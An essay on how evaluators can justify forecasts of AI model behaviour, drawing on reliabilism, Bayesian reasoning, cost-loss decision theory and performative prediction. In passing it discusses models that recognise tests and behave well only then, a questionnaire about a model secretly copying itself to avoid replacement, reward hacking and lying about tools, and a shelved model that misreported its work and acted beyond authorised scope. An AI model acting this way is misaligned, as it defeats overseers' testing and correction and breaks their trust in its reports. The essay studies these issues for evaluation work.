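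This example is awkward for a reliabilist, because if the network were right about 95% of people in general, its verdicts would seem to meet Durán's own requirement that they be true most of the time. His argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that the accuracy would last. He suspects that it might not hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs, and he says that reliability is a tendency to produce true outputs, which a good past record doesn't guarantee.

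### Applying the theory to an evaluator

Durán and Formanek defend trust in the results of computer simulations of things such as epidemics. In an evaluation, the forecasting method corresponds to the simulation, and the model under test to the epidemic. On this view, an evaluator can be justified in believing a forecast without understanding the model, so long as her method is reliable and she has suitable evidence that it is.

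Most of the indicators also apply to her case. She can verify her grader by checking that it flags the replies it should, and validate her forecasts against what happens after release, as the OpenAI researchers did when they replayed conversations. She can test for robustness by forecasting the same rate with two methods that have different weaknesses.

She has much less to offer under Durán's second type of indicator. An epidemic simulation can build on accepted ideas about how infections spread, but no comparable theory explains how training gives a model a tendency to show B. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) argues that ordinary test scores have a similar gap. Evaluators who treat a score as evidence of ability assume some theory of what it means to be capable at a task, but often leave it unstated. The paper reports that measured performance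 can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

Durán's objection to transparency applies less well to evaluating AI models. It concerns looking inside an instrument to justify believing its output. An evaluator who looks inside a model is studying the model itself, which is not circular. Computational reliabilism implies that she may not need this evidence, but it gives her no reason to ignore it.

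### Two evaluators who can't explain their success

*Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel 2012) discusses two well-known examples that challenge the idea that reliability is enough for knowledge. In the first, from Laurence BonJour (1980), Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In the second, from Keith Lehrer (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He accepts these thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer.

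Norman and Truetemp could both be evaluators. Suppose that whenever Norman hears about a new model, a rate for behaviour B comes into his head. The rate is always accurate, but he has never checked one against what the model did. Truetemp has an implant that, without his knowledge, runs thousands of realistic conversations with the model and makes him think of the rate it finds. He puts the number in his report with no idea why it occurred to him. BonJour and Lehrer would deny that either evaluator knows the rate, although both evaluators' methods are reliable.

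Goldman agreed that people find it intuitive to deny this, but thought the intuition could mislead them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how reliable those ways seem. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so people reject Norman's belief even when they hear that his power is reliable. Nagel finds this incomplete. Truetemp's implant doesn't closely resemble anything on either list, so one might expect people to have no clear view about him, yet they tend to think he lacks knowledge.

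Nagel replies that neither man's method is reliable when considered as a whole. Truetemp's method includes both having an odd thought and accepting it. He would have accepted it just as readily if the device had been reading five degrees too high, so he is lucky that it is accurate. The same applies to a careless evaluation team. If the team would sign off any figure its software produced, its whole process is unreliable, even if the software is reliable.

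A critic can repair the example by adding a mechanism that switches the implant off if it becomes inaccurate. Nagel answers that people recognise conscious acceptance as a process that works on the evidence a person is aware of, and Truetemp still has no such evidence. This answer is less convincing for a team than for a single mind, because a team could install an automatic check that few of its members understood.

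Other reliabilists add a condition. Juan Comesaña requires the belief to rest on evidence, which Norman doesn't have. Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting the procedures used to establish reliability. Adding a condition deals with the Norman and Truetemp cases, but it concedes part of BonJour's point, that reliability alone isn't enough. Durán and Formanek's requirement also starts a chain of reasons, and they admit that they can't say where it ends. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, would resist the concession, because he thinks BonJour's arguments depend on a highly questionable idea of what it is to believe rationally and responsibly.

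The evaluator with fifty successful forecasts is in a much better position than either man, because she has checked her forecasts. If Norman wrote down fifty forecasts and found that they all came true, he would have ordinary evidence that his hunches about models were worth trusting, even if he never learned where they came from. The two examples therefore support requiring evaluators to have evidence that their method is reliable, but they don't show that evaluators must understand the model.

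However, the check must be able to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Jonathan Vogel's in which Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is accurate. She learned about the tank only from the gauge, so nothing she did could have exposed a fault. An evaluator would make the same mistake if she judged her grader's accuracy by counting the replies it marked clean. She needs some replies that people have checked independently.

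### Knowing when a record will stop applying

A system's track record doesn't show which conditions it depended on, and this is the strongest practical reason for wanting to understand the system. Durán describes a program, studied by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but physicians wrongly assumed that the program was comparing patients who received the same care. If the patients with asthma did well because they received more care, a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction could make it false.

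An evaluator's record could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose all fifty models ran behind a filter that removed most instances of B, and the developer now plans to release a model without the filter. Someone who knew why B had been rare would see that the old record no longer applied, but an evaluator who knew only the rates would have no warning unless she happened to list the filter among the conditions of her forecasts.

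Knowing which conditions the behaviour depends on is enough for this, so she doesn't need a complete theory of the model. She could learn those conditions from experiments, such as running the same requests with and without the filter, so even this limited understanding doesn't always require looking inside the model.

### What tests of behaviour leave open

Two imaginary models show why tests need assumptions behind them. The first is a table that contains only an impressive answer to every request in a test of some ability. It would pass the test but could do nothing else. The second recognises test requests and sends them to a harmless component that answers them badly. It would appear to lack a dangerous ability that it has outside the test.

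Neither model is realistic, but one can invent such a pair for any set of tests and any results. Test results alone therefore never establish what a model will do with other requests. An evaluator can still make these two possibilities much less plausible. If she draws new requests at random after the developer has finished the model, nobody can have prepared a table of answers to them. If nothing distinguishes her tests from real use, the second model has no way to select its harmless component just for the tests. Her conclusions then depend on assumptions about how she chose and presented the requests, which she can investigate without any theory of the model.

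### When internal evidence counts for more

Mechanistic evidence comes from studying the computations inside a model. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (2026) uses probability theory to compare it with evidence from behaviour. In the simplest case, with two rival hypotheses about how a model works, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis).

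Suppose an evaluator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that training has taught a model to avoid behaviour B in general, rather than only when it sees the header that her testing software adds. She then tests the model with the header and gets 3,000 replies without B. Both hypotheses make this result almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Now suppose researchers search the model's internal activity for a mechanism that detects the header and suppresses B. They would find one 90% of the time if the second hypothesis were true, and would mistakenly report one 5% of the time if the first were true. Either result would change her odds more than thousands of tests did. If they find nothing, the fraction is 0.95/0.10, and the odds rise to 38 to 1. If they report a mechanism, the odds fall to about 1 to 4.5.

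If she had suspected the header, she could have learned as much by removing it and testing again. Internal evidence is most valuable when nobody knows which feature to remove, or when some conditions of real use are hard to reproduce in a test.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* also considers conditions that affect performance without being part of the ability in question, such as the format of a request. An evaluator who doesn't know which condition applies has to average over the possibilities:

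P(result | hypothesis) = sum over conditions of P(result | hypothesis, condition) × P(condition).

For example, a model that can do a task might fail 5% of the time when the request is suitable and 80% of the time when it isn't, while a model that can't do the task always fails. If the evaluator knows that her request is suitable, a failure is 20 times as likely from the incapable model as from the capable one. If there is an even chance that her request is unsuitable, the capable model fails 42.5% of the time, and a failure is only about 2.4 times as likely from the incapable model.

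The paper argues that behaviour reveals more about people's minds than about language models, because decades of research have narrowed down how people might be doing a task and how attention, motivation or limited memory affects them. Researchers know much less about what strategies a language model may have learned or how odd details of a request affect it. When many explanations fit the same behaviour, evidence from inside the model can distinguish between them.

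This argument concerns how a model does something. If the evaluator instead wants to know how often B will occur in next month's conversations, a large random sample of realistic conversations is more direct evidence, and two explanations that imply the same rate serve her equally well. Internal measurements also have error rates, and researchers would have to establish figures like the example's 90% and 5% for each method. The internal signal of being in a test that Heidari and colleagues studied was almost useless for predicting which replies would mention being in a test, so finding something inside a model does not necessarily help forecast its behaviour.

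### Asking the model what it would do

Asking the model would be much easier. Many safety benchmarks do this by describing a situation and having the model choose an action. In one, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and following the parents' instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence about what an agent built on the same model would do.

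In one example, a model is told in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid this. A real agent in that situation might be reading an email about the update among lunch plans, office jokes and a fire safety policy. It would have to realise that the email mattered, think of copying itself without being prompted, and use its tools to do it. In the questionnaire, the replacement is already singled out and copying is already suggested, so the model only has to say whether it would do it.

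Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model that answers questions and an agent: what it receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and what processing happens inside it. A questionnaire is a valid test only if behaviour stays much the same despite these differences. They regard whether it does as an open empirical question and call their own evidence preliminary. Their objection also applies to the multiple-choice questions about power-seeking that Jones and colleagues used.

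Relying on a questionnaire about what a model would do also means assuming that the model can predict itself and will report the prediction accurately. A model might be wrong about its own behaviour, or might give the answer that training has rewarded. An evaluator can test both assumptions at once by collecting the model's forecasts and then putting it in the situations described. The evaluator could usefully compare these forecasts with those of an outsider who has seen the same model's past behaviour. If the model's forecasts are more accurate, they contain information that the outsider lacked. But even if a model predicts its answers to short questions well, that would not justify trusting its forecast of what it would do two hundred steps into a programming task.

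### Testing whether an evaluator understands

Evaluators can test their own understanding in a similar way. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which someone sees the results of one set of tests and forecasts the results of another. In his main example, a developer wants a regulator's permission to release a model. The regulator adapts the developer's tests into a new set with more varied requests for the same kind of task. It describes the new tests to the developer, prevents the developer from running them, and asks for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the model will succeed at each. It then runs the tests and compares the results with the forecasts.

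If the developer's forecasts are little better than chance, Chan suggests that the regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release. The right standard is hard to choose because random guessing gets about half the answers right, but always forecasting "no" does much better if the model nearly always fails. Chan's idea of comparing the developer with a control group helps because the group would know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, but could exploit a lopsided set of answers as easily as the developer.

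Chan regards a high score as evidence that the developer understands how the model's behaviour extends to new situations. But Norman would also get a high score, as would someone who fitted a curve to past results without asking why the results followed it. Whether a high score shows understanding depends on how the second set of tests differs from the first.

Suppose a model shows behaviour B in 12 of 400 tests, always on programming tasks. One evaluator concludes that programming tasks carry a risk of B. Another looks more closely and concludes that B occurs when the model can't do what the user has demanded. The two may predict equally well on more programming tasks of the same kind, but only the second will forecast B if the new tests include impossible demands about tax returns. Tests that separate a suspected cause from what usually accompanies it therefore reveal understanding much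 better than a larger number of similar tests.

Chan also suggests judging the reasoning behind a forecast, because a regulator who punishes developers for underestimating a model's abilities gives them an incentive to overestimate. Judging the reasoning would also distinguish the two evaluators in the example before anyone ran the tests about tax returns. But a judge who also doesn't understand the model may prefer a plausible explanation to a correct one, so the explanation should have to produce successful forecasts as well.

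Chan doubts whether the exercise will always be worthwhile. A developer might learn more by running the additional tests, and perhaps nobody can forecast such results well enough for scores to distinguish good evaluators from bad ones. Another problem is that both sets of results come from tests, so if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises one, an evaluator could forecast every result correctly and still be wrong about real use. Harder tests won't solve this. To detect such errors, the regulator would have to include some forecasts about deployment and wait for the results.

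## When errors make a forecast useless

Once a model is in real use, people can compare the evaluator's forecasts with what happened, and some will have been wrong. A false forecast was never knowledge, and repeated errors can weaken her claim to know that the next one is true. Her forecasts may still be worth using, depending on the decision each one informs and what the developer would have done without it.

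### How a past error affects the next forecast

Philosophers call information that removes a belief's justification a defeater. For example, when the evaluator learns that her last forecast was far too low, she loses some of her justification for the next one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* also uses the word for facts that prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge, even if the believer is unaware of them. One such fact is that the evaluator's software added a header to her test requests without her noticing.

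The error gives her a reason to doubt that her test results indicate the real rate of B in the new model. It concerned another model, so it isn't direct evidence that B will be common in the new one. Philosophers call this kind of reason for doubt an undercutting defeater, whereas a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief itself is false.

How much an error undermines an evaluator's forecasts depends on what she claimed. If she gives ranges that she expects to contain the true rate 95% of the time, one miss in twenty is what she predicted. Five or more misses in twenty would happen only about 0.3% of the time if her claim were right and the errors were independent, so she should start giving wider ranges. She can still be justified in making weaker forecasts. If her estimates are sometimes wrong by a factor of five, and she estimates that a behaviour occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies,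 she can say with some confidence that it will occur more than 10 times per 100,000.

Further information can defeat a defeater. In a well-known example, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he was abroad and that his twin brother was in the library, which seems to defeat the witness's belief. But she is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. Similarly, learning that the cause of an error in an evaluation no longer exists can restore justification.

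Before relying on a new forecast, the evaluator has to find the real cause of the earlier error and make sure that it is absent from the new forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that software they have since changed caused the error in their worst forecast, the one for calculator hacking. They could test this without waiting for another release by using the new software to replay GPT-5.4's own conversations. If the rate of calculator hacking were still far too low, something else would have caused the error. A rate close to the observed one would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence than a correct forecast about a new model, because the engineers already know the observed rate.

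Some philosophers think that even unread evidence can defeat knowledge. In an example from Gilbert Harman, Donald is in Italy but arranges for a friend to receive letters saying that he is in San Francisco. The friend hasn't opened them and still believes, correctly, that Donald is in Italy. If the letters prevent the friend from knowing this, an unread report that the evaluator's checker is broken could prevent the evaluator from knowing that her forecast is true, even if the report is mistaken.

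If knowledge is simply a belief that could not easily have been false, it is hard to explain how a mistaken report could take away an evaluator's knowledge, because the report doesn't make her forecast any more likely to be false. *Defeasible Knowledge*, a dissertation, argues that this theory is in tension with the idea that people can lose knowledge through defeat. An evaluator who read the report and ignored it would seem unreasonable, but her belief might be as safe from error as before.

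### The cost-loss model

"Forecasts possess no intrinsic value", wrote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, whom Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote in *Decisions, decisions…!* Murphy thought that forecasts become valuable by influencing decisions. Weather forecasters often assess their value with the cost-loss model. Someone can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L that an event would cause. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from doing nothing is pL, so paying is worthwhile when

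p > C / L.

Suppose a safeguard against B costs $500 per 100,000 replies and prevents every instance, each of which would cost $50. The safeguard pays for itself if B would occur more than 10 times per 100,000 replies. If it prevented only half the instances, the threshold would be 20.

If the evaluator forecasts 60 instances per 100,000 and the true rate is 40, her forecast is 50% too high, but the developer adds the safeguard either way. If she forecasts 1.7 and the true rate is 35.2, as with calculator hacking, the developer leaves out the safeguard and loses $1,760 per 100,000 replies, when the safeguard would have cost $500. A much smaller error, such as forecasting 9 when the true rate is 11, can also reverse the decision, but it costs only $50.

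### What the developer would have done anyway

The value of a forecast depends on how the developer's decision differs from the one she would have made without it. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that B occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies and a 70% chance that it occurs twice. The average is 13.4, so without a forecast she adds the safeguard and pays $500.

A perfect forecast would let her leave out the safeguard when she doesn't need it, which would reduce her expected cost to $220. A forecast that identifies the correct rate 80% of the time, whichever it is, would reduce it to $366, so that forecast is worth $134. A forecast that is right less than about 62% of the time is worth nothing, because she would keep the safeguard whatever the evaluator said. Even after a forecast of the low rate, the high rate would be too likely for her to risk leaving it out.

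The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who updates her probabilities correctly and maximises expected value. If e is the information, a an action and U its expected value, then

sum over e of P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max of the sum over e of P(e) × U(a | e).

The left side applies when she chooses the best action after learning e, and the right side when she chooses one action in advance. She can't expect to do worse by learning e first, because she can always ignore it. A particular forecast may still mislead her, and the theorem guarantees nothing if she misjudges how reliable the forecasts are.

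David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if one could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. If neither source is a noisy version of the other, which one is more useful depends on the decision.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 illustrate this. In this hypothetical case, the developer uses the same threshold for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and considers every incident equally bad. The table compares decisions based on the simulation with decisions based on the previous model's rates, using figures published by Williams and colleagues. The avoidable cost is the total cost of the wrong decisions, expressed in incidents per 100,000 replies.

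| Safeguard pays above | Wrong decisions: simulation | Wrong decisions: previous rates | Avoidable cost: simulation | Avoidable cost: previous rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 | 3 | 3 | 29.2 | 11.8 |
| 100 per 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 10.2 | 117.0 |

Palmer and Richardson describe a scale on which decisions based only on how often an event usually occurs score 0 and decisions based on perfect forecasts score 1. With the previous model's rates as the zero point, the simulation scores about −1.5 at the lower threshold and 0.9 at the higher one.

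Calculator hacking accounts for most of the poor result at the lower threshold. Its previous rate was 11.0, so a developer without a new forecast would have added the safeguard. The good result at the higher threshold comes from lying about tools, because the simulation correctly forecast that its rate would rise from below 100 to about 200. At the lower threshold, the same accurate forecast would have been worthless, because the previous rate was already high enough to justify a safeguard.

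The negative score doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The developer would have had both the old rate and the forecast, and would have done worse by taking the forecast at face value. If she had known how often the simulation's forecasts were far too low, she could have given the old rate more weight. But before anyone had checked such forecasts, she would have had little basis for choosing the weights.

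The same forecasts can therefore be useful to one developer and harmful to another. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that a forecast's relative value is highest when the ratio of cost to loss equals the event's usual frequency. At that point, someone who knows only the usual frequency has no reason to prefer either action.

### Warnings about rare events

A developer can also use forecasts to decide which individual replies to check, which is harder when B is rare. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates when warnings are better than doing nothing. Let s be how often the event occurs, H the share of events that a warning precedes, F the share of non-events that produce a false alarm, and r the ratio of cost to loss. When r is greater than s, warnings reduce the expected loss only if

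H / F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s].

Suppose B occurs in one reply out of 1,000 and the loss from checking a reply is 2% of the loss from letting an instance of B through. The right-hand side is then about 20. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad replies and 5% of the clean ones classifies about 95% of all replies correctly, but the ratio of these two rates is only 18. For every 1,000 replies, the total loss from checks and missed instances equals the loss from letting 1.12 instances of B through, compared with 1 if there were no monitor. If B were ten times rarer, the ratio would have to exceed 200.

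A developer may care more about avoiding a disastrous month than about her average loss. In Stephenson's example, an event occurs on one day in 30 and prevention costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average total loss, but a rate of 23% best limits very large total losses, because missed events cause them.

People pay less attention to warnings that are often false. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that it can then be better to warn only at probabilities above the usual threshold of C / L. This applies to a developer who relies on tired reviewers, but not to one whose software blocks every flagged reply.

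Evaluators also give developers less useful information if they report only "yes" or "no". Palmer and Richardson compared two ways of forecasting whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. A single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with very high or very low ratios of cost to loss. An ensemble forecast, which gives the share of many runs that predict rain, was more valuable at every ratio. Similarly, an evaluator who reports a rate, rather than calling a model "acceptable", lets the developer choose the threshold.

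### Random errors, bias and blind spots

Random sampling errors tend to shrink as the evaluator runs more tests. Ten times as many tests reduce the typical random error by a factor of about three. More tests don't reduce bias, a tendency to err in one direction, but the evaluator can correct for a bias if she knows its size and it stays the same.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven, and the observed rates were about 1.5 times the forecasts on a geometric average. If the developer had multiplied every forecast by 1.5, she would have avoided one of the three wrong decisions at the lower threshold, the one about sexual content involving minors. The forecast for calculator hacking would still have been only 2.6 per 100,000. The factor of 1.5 was calculated from these same results, so it might not work for the next model.

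Asking several evaluators helps less if they make the same mistakes. If five evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a problem and their errors are independent, there is one chance in 100,000 that they all miss it. If they all use the same checker and the 10% comes from a fault in it, the chance is still 10%. For numerical forecasts, suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average of n forecasts is then

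σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

If the errors of a hundred forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is slightly less accurate than the average of two forecasts with independent errors. A developer would therefore do better to hire a second team with its own requests and checker than to hire many teams that use the first team's requests and checker.

The direction of an error also matters. In the safeguard example, overestimating B wastes at most $500 per 100,000 replies, while underestimating it when the true rate is 400 leads to $19,500 in avoidable costs. Developers should therefore worry more about underestimates when precautions are cheap. This argument is weaker if the precaution is to withhold a useful model altogether.

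An evaluator may also make no forecast about a failure because nobody thought to look for it, and a developer may treat the omission as a forecast that the failure won't happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A record of accurate forecasts about known behaviours would not have revealed these failures in advance. OpenAI could respond because the release was small and reversible, which protects against such failures better than a more precise forecast of familiar ones.

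### Newcomb's problem

A forecast can need surprisingly little accuracy to affect a decision. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. As Craig (1987) explains in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, a predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that the player would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

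Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcomes that are likely given that someone performs it. If the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the player makes, the expected values are:

- Closed box only: a × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − a) × $1,001,000 + a × $1,000

Taking only the closed box and taking both boxes have the same expected value when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $510,000, compared with $491,000 for taking both. The predictor hardly needs to do better than a coin toss for taking only the closed box to have the higher expected value, because the prize in that box is so much larger than the $1,000 in the open one.

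Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. The player's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whether or not that box holds the $1,000,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference, so causal decision theorists would take both boxes even if he were right 99.9% of the time.

Nozick supported this reasoning with another example. A man knows his father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also inclines people towards study. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the disease but wouldn't cause it, and Nozick thought it absurd to choose baseball for that reason.

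A developer could make the same mistake with statistics about safeguards. Suppose models with a safeguard misbehave more than models without one, because developers add safeguards to the models that worry them. Adding a safeguard would then be a sign that the model is likely to misbehave, but leaving it out would not make the model behave better. To use a conditional forecast, the developer needs to know how the safeguard would change the model's behaviour. Her position otherwise differs from that of the player in Newcomb's problem, because the evaluator predicts the model's behaviour and not her choice.

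The figure of 50.05% also depends on the predictor being equally accurate about both choices. Suppose that 98% of players take only the closed box, and the predictor predicts this of everyone. He is right 98% of the time, but the closed box is always full, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Isaac Levi similarly objected that a predictor who is right about most players may not be likely to be right about those who make a particular choice. Terence Horgan replied by stipulating that almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000 and almost everyone who took one got $1,000,000.

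Some philosophers think that the problem changes if the predictor is infallible. Craig, whose interest is in divine foreknowledge, distinguishes a predictor who never errs from one who could not err. With the second kind, the player can't take both boxes and find the closed one full, so Craig argues that even the usual reasoning for taking both should lead the player to take one. Nozick agreed that the player should take one box if the predictor can see the future. But Craig says that David Lewis and others would still take both boxes from an infallible predictor, because leaving the $1,000 behind can't cause the other box to be full. On the evidential theory, infallibility makes no fundamental difference, since the case for one box was already overwhelming at 99% accuracy.

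### Whether action requires knowledge

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing exactly what it will do. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) argue that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it, and that when it matters to the choice, knowing it is enough to make it an appropriate reason.

Hawthorne and Stanley draw their evidence from how people criticise one another. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if he was confident that it was and turns out to be right. Someone with a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize shouldn't sell it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose because, according to Hawthorne and Stanley, he doesn't know that it will.

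Decision theory based on probabilities offers another explanation. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so selling it for a cent is a bad deal. The doctor exposed a patient to a risk that he could perhaps have removed by checking. Schwarz objects to the knowledge requirement because people often don't know which action will turn out best. They can only consider their evidence and choose something with a good chance of success and fairly minor drawbacks. He thinks such choices can be rational even when they turn out badly.

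Hawthorne and Stanley accept that it can be rational to take a risk, and their principle concerns the reasons for taking it. A driver at a fork in the road may not know that the restaurant is on the left, but he can go left because he knows that it is probably there, or because three of the five people he asked pointed that way. In another of their examples, a surgeon is right to perform a dangerous operation that is worth the risk, but she does it for a bad reason, because she assumes that the patient won't die.

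A developer could make the same kind of mistake by releasing a model on the grounds that "B will never occur". Her decision might be right if the risk was small and the model useful, but after 3,000 tests without B she doesn't know that B will never occur. She does know the test results, and on Hawthorne and Stanley's account she can use them as a reason for releasing the model.

Both sides allow the developer to act on a forecast that she doesn't know to be true, so they disagree less about releases than it first seems. But they treat known forecasts differently. Hawthorne and Stanley favour a theory on which anything a person knows has a probability of 1 for her. Suppose that B would cost $1 billion and the next reply has a one-in-ten-million chance of showing it. By ordinary arithmetic, a check that would catch B is worth up to $100. On their theory, if the evaluator knows that the reply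 won't show B, the probability of B is 0 for her and the check is worth nothing.

It would be better to pay for the check. Hawthorne and Stanley could deny that the evaluator knows, but the developer would still need the probability to decide how to act. She doesn't need to know the exact rate of B, since she can average over the rates she considers possible, as in the safeguard example. Knowledge is more useful as a standard for what evaluators assert in their reports. An evaluator who writes "B will not occur" invites others to plan as if that were certain. She can avoid this by reporting the tests and the estimated rate instead.

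### When the stakes change the standard

Some philosophers think that whether a person knows something depends partly on how bad it would be for her to be wrong, a view called pragmatic encroachment. *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, gives the principle behind their version, that if someone knows something, it is proper for her to act on it. So a person may know that her bank will be open on Saturday if little depends on it, but not know it on the same evidence if a mistake would ruin her.

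On this view, an evaluator who has seen 3,000 clean replies might know that the next reply won't include a needless request for confirmation, but not that it won't include instructions for making chlorine gas. If checking became easier, skipping the check would be less reasonable, so the forecast would also become harder to know. It is odd that how easy a check is could affect what she knows about a model.

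Hawthorne and Stanley object that Fantl and McGrath's theory gets the explanation backwards. They think waiting until Saturday is irrational because the person doesn't know the bank will be open. They also give an example in which two laws are each 90% likely to be in force, but only 80% likely to be in force together. Breaking one law would risk a small fine, and breaking both would risk two. A person might then be able to act as though each law was in force, but not as though both were. Fantl and McGrath's theory suggests that she could know that each law is in force without knowing that both are, even after putting the two facts together herself.

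It is also unclear whose stakes should count. According to the *Critical Study of John Hawthorne, Knowledge and Lotteries and Jason Stanley*, contextualists emphasise the situation of the person who says that somebody knows something, while Hawthorne and Stanley's earlier books emphasise the situation of the person said to know it. If each person's knowledge depends only on her own stakes, the evaluator might know that a forecast is correct and explain all her evidence to the developer, who would still not know it because the developer has more to lose. It is simpler to say that they know the same things, but the developer needs stronger evidence before she acts.

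In the theory of inductive risk, the stakes are not part of the definition of knowledge, but they affect how hypotheses should be tested. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. He thought they should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid these judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that it is the right one.

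Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, experts examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. If they count borderline cases as tumours, they are more likely to exaggerate the danger, and if they don't, they are more likely to miss it.

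An evaluator has the same choice when it is unclear whether a reply is an instance of B. If she leaves it to her checker, the checker's instructions determine which error is more likely, and the estimated rate the developer sees already reflects that choice. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability is still good, but she should also say how many replies were borderline and what the rate would be if she counted them all as B. A developer with more to lose can then use the higher figure.

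## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Suppose the evaluator forecasts 60 instances of B per 100,000 replies, and the developer responds with a safeguard that prevents all of them. The observed rate is then zero. Compared with that rate, the forecast looks badly wrong, even if the model would have shown B exactly 60 times per 100,000 replies without the safeguard.

A forecast about an AI system can affect its own accuracy if it leads people to repair the system or stop its release. The forecast can also end up in the training text of later models, or reach the system while it is working.

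### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. In his main example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and all try to withdraw their money. The rumour is false when it begins, but the withdrawals make it true. Merton also described the opposite, a self-defeating prediction, which would have come true if people had not responded to it.

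In *Reflexive Predictions* (1963), the philosopher Roger Buck called a prediction reflexive only if it would have had a different truth value had it spread differently, for instance if the forecaster had kept it secret. He also required that people had believed it and acted on it. If the developer ignores the forecast of 60 and fixes B by accident while changing something else, the forecast is wrong but not reflexive.

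Buck's definition suits predictions that are either true or false. For probabilities and rates, researchers use the broader term "performative prediction", meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

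Medicine has examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that forecast which patients will soon have to return. A high-risk forecast can lead to extra care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The second kind of error is more dangerous because the forecast looks correct in the hospital's records.

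An evaluator who publishes a self-defeating forecast gives up the chance to know that it is true. If she had kept her forecast of 60 to herself, it would have been true, and she might have known it. Once the developer reads it and adds the safeguard, the forecast is false, so she can't have known it, though most developers would think the safeguard is worth that loss.

### A release that never happened

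A forecast can also prevent the events that would have tested it. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The company's own testing had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work.

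Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to reduce its effort when a task was difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh this improvement in persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

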